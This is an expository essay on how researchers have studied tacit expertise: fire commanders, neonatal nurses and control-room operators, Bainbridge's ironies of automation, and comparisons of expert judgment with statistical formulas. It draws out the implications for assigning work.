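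The captain showed his expertise in how quickly he changed the plan. But his first assessment was wrong because he had not looked at the upper floors, and the researchers judged his early attempts to catch up "too little, too late". A fire department's record of the time to containment and the number of people rescued would not show the error or the recovery. The account is also the captain's own, given about four years after the event.

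### Assigning crews as part of the skill

In earlier examples, one person had the expertise and a supervisor or software assigned the work, but a fire commander has the expertise and also assigns the work. Much of the captain's work at the apartment building was deciding which crew should go where, and in what order, as the tasks changed.

Several other commanders made assignments that depended on details a dispatch system might lack. One captain knew within minutes that he would need a second wave of crews, but delayed calling them because too many units setting up at once would get in each other's way. He used the time to work out where each would go. Another commander, whose crew was wet and tired from a garage fire, had to judge whether they were fit to go straight to a burning lumberyard.

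Commanders also judged how far to trust what people told them, and they could misjudge this when they did not know the person. During a factory fire, a captain on the roof reported that the fire was getting out of control in a section the commander could not see. The two were not used to working together, and the captain felt that his warning was not being taken seriously. He had to climb down and repeat it face to face. The commander lacked the soft information needed to judge how far to trust the captain's report.

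A good firefighter is not necessarily good at allocating people. One commander got caught up in a rescue and went into the building himself, and communication suffered and equipment ended up in the wrong places. A department that promoted officers on their record as firefighters could make the same mistake as the plant that ranked operators by their routine work.

### How much the interviews can establish

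Klein and colleagues did not measure how good the decisions were, and say they were interested in how commanders decided, not in whether they were right. The 80% figure therefore describes how veterans think. It does not show that recognition produced better results than comparing options would have, or that these officers would have outperformed a colleague sent in their place. An assignment system needs an estimate of how much better one officer would perform than another on each type of task, which the study does not provide.

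Klein later found 25 decisions labelled as poor in a database of decisions. Lack of experience was by far the most common cause. Fewer resulted from a lack of timely information, and in a third group the decision maker had the information but explained away each sign of trouble. This fits the idea that experience helps, but we can't tell from poor decisions alone how often inexperienced people decide well. The third group also suggests that people can confidently recognize a situation and be wrong. Experience can build real skill only in a valid environment, where cues are reliably related to outcomes.

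Another difficulty is that people reconstruct the past when they describe it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued in 1977, from laboratory studies, that people often cannot report what influenced their own behaviour. The fire researchers replied that people remember unusual events at work better than routine ones, and that they had asked officers what they saw, heard and thought at particular moments, never simply why they did something. They also pointed out that they had first asked about options and rules, which pushed officers towards describing comparisons, yet the officers insisted that they had not decided that way.

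This is good evidence against the suspicion that officers told the interviewers what they wanted to hear. It is weaker evidence that the officers compared no options, since someone might consider an alternative for a second or two and not remember it. The researchers concede that the officers may have misremembered, and they offer the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm support for the model.

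The percentages also depend on what counts as a decision. If an officer could think of no alternative, the interviewers asked what options a foolish novice might consider, and sometimes suggested some. Any moment with at least two options then counted as a decision point. Commanders were unlikely to have weighed options that only a novice would consider, so including more of these moments would raise the share of decisions coded as recognition. Colleagues read and questioned each analysis, but the team did not formally check whether two coders working separately would classify the same decisions alike.

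The researchers argue that picking difficult incidents should have overrepresented deliberation, which makes the low share of comparisons more striking. That seems right, but it does not address how the officers were selected. Some fire departments decided which officers the team could interview, and all the officers interviewed had served at least 12 years and reached command rank. The sample therefore left out officers whose careers had ended because they acted on confident but mistaken recognition. A later study partly fills this gap by comparing experienced commanders with less experienced ones, who deliberated more over options and relied less on recognition. However, this study too shows a difference in how commanders decide, not in how well they decide.

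### Watching commanders at a forest fire

A follow-up study, *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990), reduced some of these problems by having two observers live for eight days with the teams managing a group of forest fires that burned for a month and involved four thousand people. The researchers studied 17 commanders with a median of 24 years' experience and analysed 110 decision points. They discussed 50 of these during the fire, mostly within two days of the decision, and collected the rest in interviews three and five months later.

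This time the coders classified how the commander understood the situation separately from how the commander chose what to do. Two coders working independently on a sample of 18 decisions agreed 89% of the time on the first and 94% on the second.

Forest fire commanders relied on recognition much less than city commanders did. They used it for both questions in 51% of decisions, and they compared possible actions in 45%. The researchers had predicted a drop, because commanders of a forest fire have more time and must coordinate with many more people. Nearly a third of the decisions took less than 30 seconds, but the median decision took between five minutes and an hour.

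Taynor and colleagues add that the earlier study would have produced a higher figure in any case, because it counted a decision as recognition even if the commander had first weighed several interpretations of the situation, as long as only one action then came to mind. That rule would raise the wildland figure only from 51% to 55%. The stricter treatment of mixed cases may account for more of the difference, since the new coding counted a decision as comparison if it involved any comparing, and most such decisions also involved some recognition. Even so, the 80% from the city fires looks like a result for experienced people acting alone and in a hurry, not for experts in general.

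Commanders compared options more often when a decision was organisational, which bears directly on assigning work. Seventy-nine of the decisions concerned the commander's own job, such as where to cut a firebreak, and commanders compared options in 38% of these. The other 31 were organisational, such as how to absorb staff transferred from another fire or win another team's agreement to a change of plan, and commanders compared options in 61% of them. The researchers attribute the difference to commanders having spent their careers on fires and knowing somewhat less about organisations. Another possible reason is that decisions about people have more sides to consider and can usually wait a little longer.

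Experienced people seem to make many of their decisions about colleagues by weighing reasons they can state. For example, when a top-level team took over the largest fire, the area commander sent the less qualified team it replaced to another growing fire nearby. This saved the cost of sending them home and got the new fire staffed sooner, and he also knew that a team feels hurt when it has to hand over its fire. The first two reasons could quite easily go into an assignment system. The third is soft information, but it can also be put into words.

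The forest service already had a formal qualification system for assignment, which documented each firefighter's training and determined which roles they could take. The commanders also drew on what they knew about one another from years of fighting the same fires, including whose judgement they could trust. This helped people work together once they were at the fire. Coders judged that knowledge of other team members' goals and intentions was critical in 85% of the decisions.

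### The critical decision method

The interviews grew into a general technique, the critical decision method, which Klein and MacGregor set out in detail. It adapts the critical incident technique, which John Flanagan developed in 1954 for analysing jobs. The method concentrates on unusual incidents that someone handled well only because of experience. Experts have little to say about routine work because their skill at it has become automatic, and on a completely new problem even an expert is a novice.

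The interviewer and the expert choose such a case, and the expert tells the story briefly. They then make a timeline, often with a sketch map, and go through it twice, once for changes in how the expert understood the situation and once for decisions. The interviewer asks what the expert saw or heard, what earlier case the situation resembled, what information was missing, what would have happened without the action, and where a less experienced person would have gone wrong. Researchers had used versions of the method with groups including tank platoon leaders, design engineers and paramedics.

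Finding the right experts to interview is hard. Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of experience are not always closely related to performance, and that junior people with better skills may never get the chance to demonstrate them. Operator B is in this position if B never faces a plant upset. Highly skilled people may also avoid a long interview if they are not very talkative. The method was meant to support training and the design of decision aids, and using it to rate individuals raises further problems.

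### Neonatal nurses and an ambiguous disease

Hospitals offered a different test of the method, because a nurse's suspicion eventually turns out to be right or wrong. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) studied how neonatal intensive-care nurses recognise necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that kills part of a newborn's bowel. Between 20% and 40% of affected babies died. Early detection is vital, but most premature babies show at least one early sign at some point, often only because their digestion is immature.

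The study covered 19 nurses at three hospitals. Fourteen had at least five years in neonatal intensive care, and their managers had named them as experts in assessing patients. The other five had one to three years. Each nurse described a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease. The interviewer then asked for a case in which her suspicion was wrong and one in which she had missed the early signs. Asking about errors was better than collecting only successes, but the nurses still chose which cases to describe, so the interviews don't measure how often they were right.

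Militello split the accounts into 117 stages, each beginning when the nurse's view of the baby changed, and recorded the cues and the level of concern at each. Independent coders agreed well on both. The cues fell into three groups:

- **Early signs in the gut**, such as a swelling belly, undigested food in the stomach or hidden blood in the stool.
- **Signs of infection**, such as a change in colour or activity, more pauses in breathing, or simply the look of the baby.
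- **Late signs**, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen or visible blood in the stool.

When an experienced nurse saw one or two early signs, she became suspicious, watched for more, and checked the baby's chart for an innocent explanation. If she saw two or more early signs together with signs of infection, she usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge so that they could stop feeding the baby and investigate. If she saw any late sign, she called the doctor immediately.

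Nursing textbooks already listed the common signs, but they often failed to separate early signs from late ones and paid little attention to signs outside the gut. The nurses mainly added knowledge of which combinations mattered and what to expect next. Once Militello had drawn this knowledge out, much of it fitted into a short table and three rules, and she proposed building it into training and electronic charts. In Collins's terms, this part of the nurses' knowledge was relational, because they could describe it once someone asked in the right way. "The look of the baby" is harder to reduce to a rule, but a nurse can still record that it worries her.

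To her surprise, Militello found few differences between the two groups of nurses. She suggests that two years may be enough to learn the strategies for this disease. The less experienced group had only five nurses, so the study could easily have missed a real difference, and knowing a strategy doesn't guarantee that a nurse will apply it well on a night shift. But if she is right, this tacit knowledge is not rare, and a hospital would gain little by assigning these babies only to nurses with ten years' service.

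### Recording worry without an explanation

Hospital early warning systems score a patient's vital signs and prompt staff to call for help when the score is bad. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) reports that these tools often include the nurse's worry as a criterion, so that a nurse can call for help when the other signs do not indicate deterioration. The paper reviews 22 articles to define worry in this setting, because its meaning is not always clear.

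A checklist of the observations behind a nurse's worry, such as the Dutch Early Nurse Worry Indicator Score, can make that worry more precise. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a study of patients on surgical wards, found that a checklist of this kind could help identify those who went on to have complications or other adverse events. Among these patients, nurses often said they were worried because the patient reported feeling worse. Some of what looks like a nurse's intuition may therefore come from listening to patients, whom a hospital could also ask directly. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, combine signs of nurses' concern with clinical data in a statistical model.

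Such a signal may help an assignment system pick out the hard tasks that look routine at first. Suppose that operators in the control-room example can flag a task that worries them before anyone takes it on. They flag half of the ten upsets and five of the 90 routine tasks, and the plant gives all ten flagged tasks to B and divides the rest at random so that A and B still do 50 each. Expected failures fall from 4.8 to about 3.9 per hundred tasks, more than two-fifths of the improvement that perfect knowledge would bring. Operators don't have to explain their worry for this to work, but they do have to flag selectively. If they also flagged half of the routine tasks, the flag would carry no information, and expected failures would return to 4.8.

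## Observation of operators in process control rooms

The worked example divided a plant's work into a hundred tasks, but the tasks in a real control room are hard to count. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, remarks that a visitor notices the quiet first. Operators in refineries, steelworks and power stations sit in front of several screens showing pipes, valves and numbers, talk in low voices and occasionally change a value. Interviews about one dramatic incident would miss most of this work, so several research teams have sat in control rooms and watched.

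### Work that is hard to count

Automatic controls make most moment-to-moment adjustments. An operator sets a target, such as a furnace temperature, and a feedback loop supplies the energy to reach it. The operator watches for drift, corrects the targets, tests standby equipment and diagnoses failures. In a typical refinery crew, one console operator does this from the screens while two to five field operators walk the plant. The field operators check whether the sensors are reading correctly and are the first to reach a disturbance.

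Unlike mass production, Kluge notes, control-room work has no definite cycle and no emphasis on speed, so piece rates do not suit it. Results also depend on things the operator does not choose, such as the sulphur content of the crude oil. The operator's goals also conflict. Taking a unit off line to find a fault is safe but expensive, and scoring operators on output would penalize those who do it.

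A quiet shift leaves few entries in any record. For *Site Visit #1*, researchers working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) interviewed operators at a nuclear plant outside the United States, where the estimate was 20 to 25 display changes in a normal 11-hour shift, or about one every half hour, and 50 to 60 in a busy one. When something goes wrong, the record fills up too fast to be much use for rating individual operators. According to Kluge, a severe failure at a nuclear plant can change the status of 500 alarm indicators in the first minute, and a whole crew responds to them.

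Counting actions can rank less skilled operators above more skilled ones. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites studies of operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators made the fewest possible actions, and the output moved smoothly to the new level. With inexperienced operators, the output swung back and forth around the target, and each swing needed another correction. The novice would look more industrious in an action log, but a chart of the output would immediately show the difference in skill, even if the expert could not explain the timing of their actions.

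### Watching nuclear operators on ordinary shifts

Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*, studied how operators monitor a plant when little is happening, by observing and interviewing operators at two Canadian plants. Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, describes one control room as older, with almost entirely analogue instruments, and the other as slightly more computerised. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* added a third, more automated plant, where the team watched 11 operators for about 88 hours. Vicente, Mumaw and Roth (2004) report totals of 38 operators and about 288 hours for all three plants, which leaves 27 operators and roughly 200 hours for the first two.

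Observations of control room operators found that monitoring a normal shift was closer to problem solving than to waiting for a rare signal against a calm background, as people had commonly assumed it to be. The background was noisy, for reasons that *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks* (Su and Yurcik, 2005) summarises. Some component or instrument was always broken, missing or under repair, and the same alarm might sound because a part had failed or because someone was mending it. To tell the difference, operators relied on conversations at shift changes, log books, binders covering the past few weeks, calls to field operators and their own walks through the plant. Much of this information is soft and goes out of date within days.

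Operators also altered the control room to suit the work, which Roth calls "finishing the design". They removed meaningless changes, created information the designers had not provided and made important readings stand out. One operator might leave the door of a chart recorder open as a reminder to keep checking it. Another might set an alarm to sound when a slow change had gone far enough. The operators whom the NRC's researchers interviewed also kept preferred sets of displays on the screens, and they often walked to a screen that had the button they needed instead of working through menus with an unreliable light pen.

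| What the operator does | Purpose | What an action log would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the threshold of an alarm when a reading hovers around it | Fewer meaningless alarms | A change to a warning setting |
| Builds a trend display for one variable | Shows where the variable is heading | A few commands, then nothing |
| Leaves a chart recorder's door open | A reminder to look at it | Nothing |
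| Sets up displays before a planned power change | Saves time when work gets busy | Activity with no apparent cause |
| Walks the plant and talks to field operators | Finds out what is under repair | No input at the console |

Software that scored this log the way a warehouse scores idle time would count the walk and the open door as doing nothing, and might count the altered alarm as a deviation. At the plant in the NRC interviews, an operator needs the shift supervisor's approval to change an alarm threshold and must record the change. The plant already has to keep these records, and if they included the reason for each change, they would be better evidence of skill than a count of actions.

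An operator who appears to be doing nothing may not be monitoring the plant. The NRC shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the NRC proposed fines for 33 of the plant's 36 licensed operators. Requiring more log entries would not reliably catch this inattention because, as Bainbridge notes, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More activity is not clearly a good sign either. Jensen (2015), in *Field study confirms the belief that keeping busy helps control room operators*, found support for that belief on night shifts, so some of a busy operator's activity may serve mainly to keep them awake.

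The Canadian studies describe how operators work in three plants but do not measure how well they work. Nobody compared operators who built their own displays and reminders with operators who did not. The studies are most useful as a list of things to check before concluding that a quiet operator adds little.

### When a workaround breaks the rules

Carvalho, Santos and Vidal observed five crews at a Brazilian nuclear plant for about 24 hours during a planned shutdown and start-up (*Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies*, 2008). Some of what they saw suggests that not every departure from procedure reflects expertise.

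Soon after the reactor stopped, instrument tests filled the control room with pointless alarms. The supervisor suggested silencing them inside an automation cabinet, which was against the rules. Carvalho and colleagues thought this would clearly help, because the reactor was already shut down and the noise was disturbing the crew. But the reactor operator had said that the crew could not tell whether equipment was stopping because of the tests or a real fault, so silencing the alarms could also have hidden one that mattered.

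In another incident, a pressure rise from 33 to 36 bar caused the automatic system to block one of three circuits that were removing heat from the reactor. The crew discussed physically bypassing the interlock, the safety device that had blocked the circuit, which would have been a violation. The reactor operator then remembered that the last time they had lowered the pressure with a spray system, which the rules allowed.

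The most valuable observation in the study may have been made by a field operator who, while walking around during start-up, noticed water leaking from a tank that had no alarm in the control room. The control room showed the tank's level only on a side-panel chart. If the level had fallen far enough, the reactor could have shut down automatically. A field operator who walked around less would have had a tidier record of completed jobs but might have missed the leak.

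Someone who knows the plant therefore has to judge each workaround, because an assignment system that penalized all of them would stop operators from making useful adaptations, and one that rewarded them as signs of expertise would encourage operators to bypass interlocks.

### Losing direct contact with the process

The nuclear operators had always worked at a distance from the reactor. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor at Harvard Business School, studied pulp and paper mills where working at a distance from the process was new. According to her website, her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) draws on in-depth studies, over several years, of workplaces that had recently moved to computers.

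Before the mills were computerised, workers judged the process by their senses. A boiler operator listened to the boiler and looked at the colour of the fire. A paper machine operator could tell how dry the paper was from the static electricity in his hair. Zuboff called such knowledge action-centred, because people acquire it by doing the work on the spot and seldom need to put it into words. It is close to what Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge. After computerisation, the same people sat in a control room reading numbers, and they needed what Zuboff called intellective skill, the ability to reason from symbols about a process they could no longer see or touch.

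Many operators could learn to work from the screens, which gave them information they could not have got by listening. At one mill, which Zuboff called Tiger Creek, the system at first gave production workers the same cost and price figures as the managers, and the workers used them to make very profitable changes to the process. But if no sensor measured what operators used to smell or hear, they could not relearn that cue in the control room, and they described feeling further from the job than ever.

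Zuboff relied on observation and interviews during a difficult change, so her evidence cannot show how much worse or better the mills ran without the lost cues. Workers outside paper mills use such cues too. *Computerized Manufacturing and Sensory Perception*, by Bohle, Milkau and Rose, discusses workers in computerised factories who are guided by the sound of a machine and a feeling for the material. How much disappears depends on the plant. Kluge notes that operators of a steel caster may still see the molten metal through a window, while a nuclear process is the least visible of all. She also lists, among the operator's tasks, walking through the unit to keep a "process feel".

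The mills are also a reason to distrust old performance records after a change of equipment. The operator who ran a boiler best by ear may not run it best from a screen, so the ranking of two operators can reverse even though neither has changed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what is left for people once engineers have automated everything they can. Her argument runs as follows:

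1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. The operator gets the remainder, an arbitrary collection that nobody chose to suit a human being.
2. The operator also has to monitor the automatic system and take over if it fails.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, the knowledge to diagnose a fault, and an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift just to build up that picture.
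4. People acquire and keep all of these by controlling the process, which is what the automation has stopped them doing.
5. Since operators take over when something is wrong, they need more skill than usual at that moment, and they have less.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues that taking away the easy parts of the job can make "the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult". Its final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

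Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A trial in a new system's first few years would therefore make it look safer than it will be once its first operators retire, because they had learned the work without the automation.

The argument applies more strongly to some plants than to others. Operators at a plant with frequent alarms get plenty of practice on the job. Kluge points out that batch plants start up often while continuous refineries do so very rarely, so refinery operators can half forget a procedure that is routine for batch operators. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought that if this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not be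 built. She did not try to show that automation makes plants worse overall, and it may well prevent more failures than out-of-practice operators mishandle.

In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge recommended that operators maintain their manual skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or by practising on a simulator where that isn't feasible. Trainers cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies instead of set responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

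### Assigning work changes who can do it

Bainbridge criticised the common approach to automation of giving people and machines whatever each does best, because it ignores how people keep their skills. The same objection applies to assigning tasks among people. The rule Wu and colleagues derived takes each person's expected results as given. Software that keeps updating its estimates will detect when someone's skill declines, but it will not account for its own assignments causing the decline.

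Suppose that operator A succeeds on half of all upsets but would reach 70% by regularly handling two out of every ten, while operator B stays at 90%. Once A has improved, sharing the upsets this way causes 0.44 more failures per hundred tasks than giving them all to B. But when B is away and A has to handle all ten, A's practice prevents two failures. Sharing therefore reduces total failures if B is away more than about 18% of the time. B may not miss that much work through holidays and illness, but will eventually retire.

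The figures are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 20-point improvement. If A learned nothing from two upsets in ten, the plant would have more failures. A also has to learn before reaching 70%, preferably on a simulator.

The opposite policy, which keeps B away from upsets because A looks better on routine work, does more lasting damage. B's skill fades without use. If the plant later tries B on a few upsets, the results will be poor because of the earlier assignments, but they will seem to justify those assignments. Software that takes over routine work from everyone could have a similar effect, since operators learn to recognize abnormal readings partly by watching normal ones.

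### How much skill people lose

Most of this depends on how fast unused skill declines, and the direct evidence from process control is thin. The studies of smooth control that Bainbridge cites compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, rather than following an operator through years of monitoring. Kluge explains that a decline would matter because operators often have to perform a rare task, such as restarting a unit, nearly perfectly on the first attempt after a long gap. She quotes an estimate that petrochemical plants lose 3% to 8% of capacity to non-routine situations, but faulty equipment causes some of that loss, and the estimate does not separate out the part due to lost skill.

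Research on other tasks supports the general claim. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) pooled studies of people who had learned a task and then not used it. After more than a year, average performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, a very large drop. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, which is a concern for fault diagnosis. However, many of the people in such studies had trained only briefly, and an operator with twenty years' practice may forget more slowly.

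*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the difference. Still, it measured how skilled people perform when the machine is not helping, which was Bainbridge's concern.

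### Recording what operators know before they retire

A plant can also try to record what experts know before they leave. The Canadian field studies did this by hand and needed hundreds of hours to describe how operators monitor a plant in general, without fully documenting any one expert. Language models could make the interviewing much cheaper.

*Leveraging LLMs for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin et al., 2025) presents an AI agent that questions one employee after another to reconstruct missing descriptions of a company's data. In 864 simulations, the agent recovered 94.9% of the information. It could do so without reaching the only specialist, because colleagues had picked up pieces of what the specialist knew. But the companies and employees were simulated, and every missing fact was something an employee could state, which makes the knowledge relational in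 Collins's terms. The test did not cover knowledge like that of the operator who gauged the paper by the static in his hair.

*Knowledge Sharing in Manufacturing using Large Language Models* (Kernan Freire et al., 2024) describes a slightly earlier system used in a real factory. Staff could ask questions of a model that drew on factory documents and notes from expert operators. Those who tried it thought it would help them find information and resolve problems faster, but they preferred to learn from a human expert when one was available. The study recorded their opinions but did not measure whether they fixed faults better with the system.

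Sensors might capture some of what interviews miss. A microphone beside a boiler can record the sound that an operator used to listen for, and if the plant also records when the operator intervened, software may learn which sounds came before trouble. But it would need enough examples of trouble, and a well-run boiler has few, partly because faults that operators prevent never appear in the data.

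Testing operators in a simulator is a fairer way to judge a system for recording expert knowledge than counting the facts it has stored. The plant could give some new operators the recorded material and others only the usual training, then put both groups through upsets that the retiring expert had handled but the recordings did not cover. If the first group did no better, the plant would know that the recordings had not passed on the expert's skill.

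## Comparisons of expert judgment with outcomes and formulas

The field studies describe how commanders, nurses and operators work, but mostly do not establish how good the results of that work are. Other researchers compared experts' judgments with what happened and often tested whether a simple formula would have done better, but paid little attention to how the experts think.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

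The psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison famous in 1954 with a review of about 20 studies. In each, people (mostly clinical psychologists) and a simple statistical model predicted the same outcome, such as academic success or a patient's tendency toward violence. The models used only part of the information the clinicians had but were more accurate in almost every case.

Kahneman and Klein review this history in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), having come to it from opposite sides. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had led the interviews with fire commanders. They also report a much larger count by Grove and colleagues (2000), who pooled 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63 studies, people did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference. The experts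 therefore matched or beat the formula in more than half of the studies, which is better than the usual retelling suggests. But a tie is also a good result for the formula, because it costs less to run once built.

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. Each time, he felt that he knew the candidate and could tell how well the candidate would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt as certain about each new candidate as before.

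Supervisors make the same kind of prediction when they assign work by their sense of who is good. Grove and colleagues found some of the largest advantages for formulas in predicting job turnover and occupational choice. Baseball scouts often gave too much weight to a player's appearance.

### How an expert can know more and still lose

Much of the formula's advantage comes from consistency. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he estimated the weight they gave to each of the test's 11 scales and built a formula from those weights. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modeled on. Each formula contained only its clinician's own habits, so its advantage must have come from applying those habits the same way every time.

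The lens model, a standard framework for such comparisons, separates what a judge loses through inconsistency from what the judge adds:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

Here $r_a$ is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes. $R_e$ measures how well the best simple formula predicts the outcomes from the recorded cues, and $R_s$ measures how well a simple formula predicts the judge's predictions from the same cues. $G$ measures how closely the two formulas agree. $C$ is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the usual pattern when doing so makes the prediction more accurate, for instance after noticing something that nobody recorded.

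With invented values of 0.6 for $R_e$, 0.7 for $R_s$, 0.9 for $G$ and zero for $C$, the judge's accuracy is 0.38. A Goldberg-style model of the judge, which applies the same weights consistently, reaches 0.54. If $C$ is 0.15, the judge's accuracy rises to 0.46. The judge would be more accurate than the model only if $C$ exceeded about 0.28.

Tacit expertise would show up in that last term. An expert can therefore know things that the records lack and still do worse than a formula, because the expert's inconsistency lowers accuracy more than the extra knowledge raises it. A firm that replaced this expert with the formula would gain accuracy, but it would gain more if it also found a way to add what the expert notices to the formula. Researchers have since devised a test for whether physicians' decisions contain such extra information.

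The comparisons also cover only part of what experts do, which is to make forecasts about cases that somebody has already described. The fire captain at the apartment building had to find the fire, and he changed his plan several times in a few minutes as new facts came in. Kahneman and Klein list what an organisation needs before it can build a useful formula, including the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Packing boxes meets all of these requirements, but a chemical plant fault that happens once in three years lacks at least the body of similar cases.

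### What newer machine prediction adds

Newer systems can use a neural network to take in a scan itself instead of a few figures extracted from it. This weakens a reply that Meehl's critics could make, that clinicians see things that never become numbers. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis of early allograft dysfunction* (2025), six radiologists used ultrasound images and clinical data to judge whether a transplanted organ was working properly. The network outperformed them by about 30% on every measure. With its help, the radiologists' accuracy rose by 12% to 17%, so they seem to have achieved only about half of the possible improvement.

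The study is very small, with only six readers, but the pattern resembles the one Meehl found. It also suggests that people who can see a better answer may not use it, a problem Meehl did not have to consider.

Some decisions have already moved to formulas with good results. Kahneman and Klein describe personal lending as an unequivocal improvement, with faster, cheaper decisions that depend less on an applicant's race or gender. The hiring algorithms that Li and colleagues tested also picked far more successful applicants than the company's recruiters did. In these cases the machine had most of the relevant information, whereas a network cannot use the smell of a pulp mill if the mill has no sensor for it.

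### Years in practice as a measure of skill

Many workplaces use seniority as a proxy for skill when they assign difficult jobs. Researchers have tested this proxy more thoroughly in medicine than in most fields. In *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) collected 62 evaluations that related doctors' performance to their age or years in practice.

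| What the studies measured | Evaluations | Found some decline with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 12 | 12 |
| Following standards for diagnosis, screening and prevention | 24 | 15 |
| Following standards for treatment | 19 | 14 |
| Patients' outcomes | 7 | 4 |
| All | 62 | 45 |

In 32 of the 45, performance declined on every outcome the researchers assessed. Of the evaluations outside that group, 13 found no association, two found that performance rose with experience and then fell, and only two found any improvement without a later decline.

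Among studies of deaths, Choudhry and colleagues judged the strongest to be one that followed 39,007 heart attack patients and the 4,546 doctors who treated them. Mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had left medical school, after the researchers adjusted for how many such patients each doctor saw. The margin of error was wide. Years since training and amount of recent practice are therefore separate measures, and a personnel file usually contains only the first.

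Choudhry and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that doctors learn their methods in training and do not always update them. In one survey, doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in heart-attack drugs that trials had shown to work, and less likely to believe in one that trials had discredited. Part of the pattern may be specific to doctors who trained before evidence-based medicine became normal, in which case it could fade.

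Most of these studies tested whether doctors knew current facts and followed current guidelines, the kind of knowledge people can write down. A doctor who excels at puzzling cases could score badly. Choudhry and colleagues acknowledge that long-serving doctors may be better diagnosticians or have better judgment in complex cases, and that nobody had rigorously assessed either possibility.

Later reviews are more favorable to experience but still don't support using it as a proxy for quality of care. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* found no clear link with overall quality, but more experienced doctors gave safer care, particularly in surgery. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 17 studies covering 7.3 million patients. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, but in the three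 studies of medical care outside surgery, younger doctors' patients did better. The researchers rated seven of the 17 studies as having a severe or critical risk of bias, and the age at which a surgeon counted as "older" ranged from 45 to 65. A system that assigned work by doctors' age or seniority could therefore overrate older doctors in one department of a hospital and underrate them in another.

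Doctors still differ in skill. *The medical competence of health care providers in sub-Saharan Africa* (2024) tested 16,127 providers in 11 countries on written cases. In most groups, the weakest 15% could correctly manage at most one case in five, while the best 10% managed more than half. Recorded characteristics of the providers and their facilities together explained only 11.7% of the variation. The written cases revealed differences that personnel records mostly missed, and such a test takes far less time than collecting years of outcome data.

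Experts can also perform worse when someone else prepares the case for them. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, a list of the signs visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse, even though every sign on the list was present. The list apparently interfered with the experienced doctors' own way of picking out the relevant signs. Software that attaches a summary to each job might therefore help new staff and hinder experts.

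### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein began their joint work expecting to disagree, and found that they agreed on when to trust professional intuition. Skilled intuition is recognition, so it can develop only if two conditions hold:

1. The environment is valid, meaning that its cues have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person need not be able to name the cues.
2. The person has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is prompt and clear.

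A valid environment can still involve luck. In poker, for example, good players make better bets even though they lose many hands. Picking shares is not a valid environment, because the price already reflects the public information available to traders.

Confidence is not on the list because people cannot tell whether their own intuitions come from skill. How sure they feel depends largely on whether the information fits together, and weak information can fit together very well. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. A system that assigns each job to the worker who reports the most confidence would be relying on a poor proxy.

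Feedback can also mislead when experts help cause the outcomes they predict. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by hand and did not wash between patients, so he was infecting them. A supervisor can make a milder form of this mistake by giving the worst equipment to the workers he thinks are weakest and then treating their results as confirmation.

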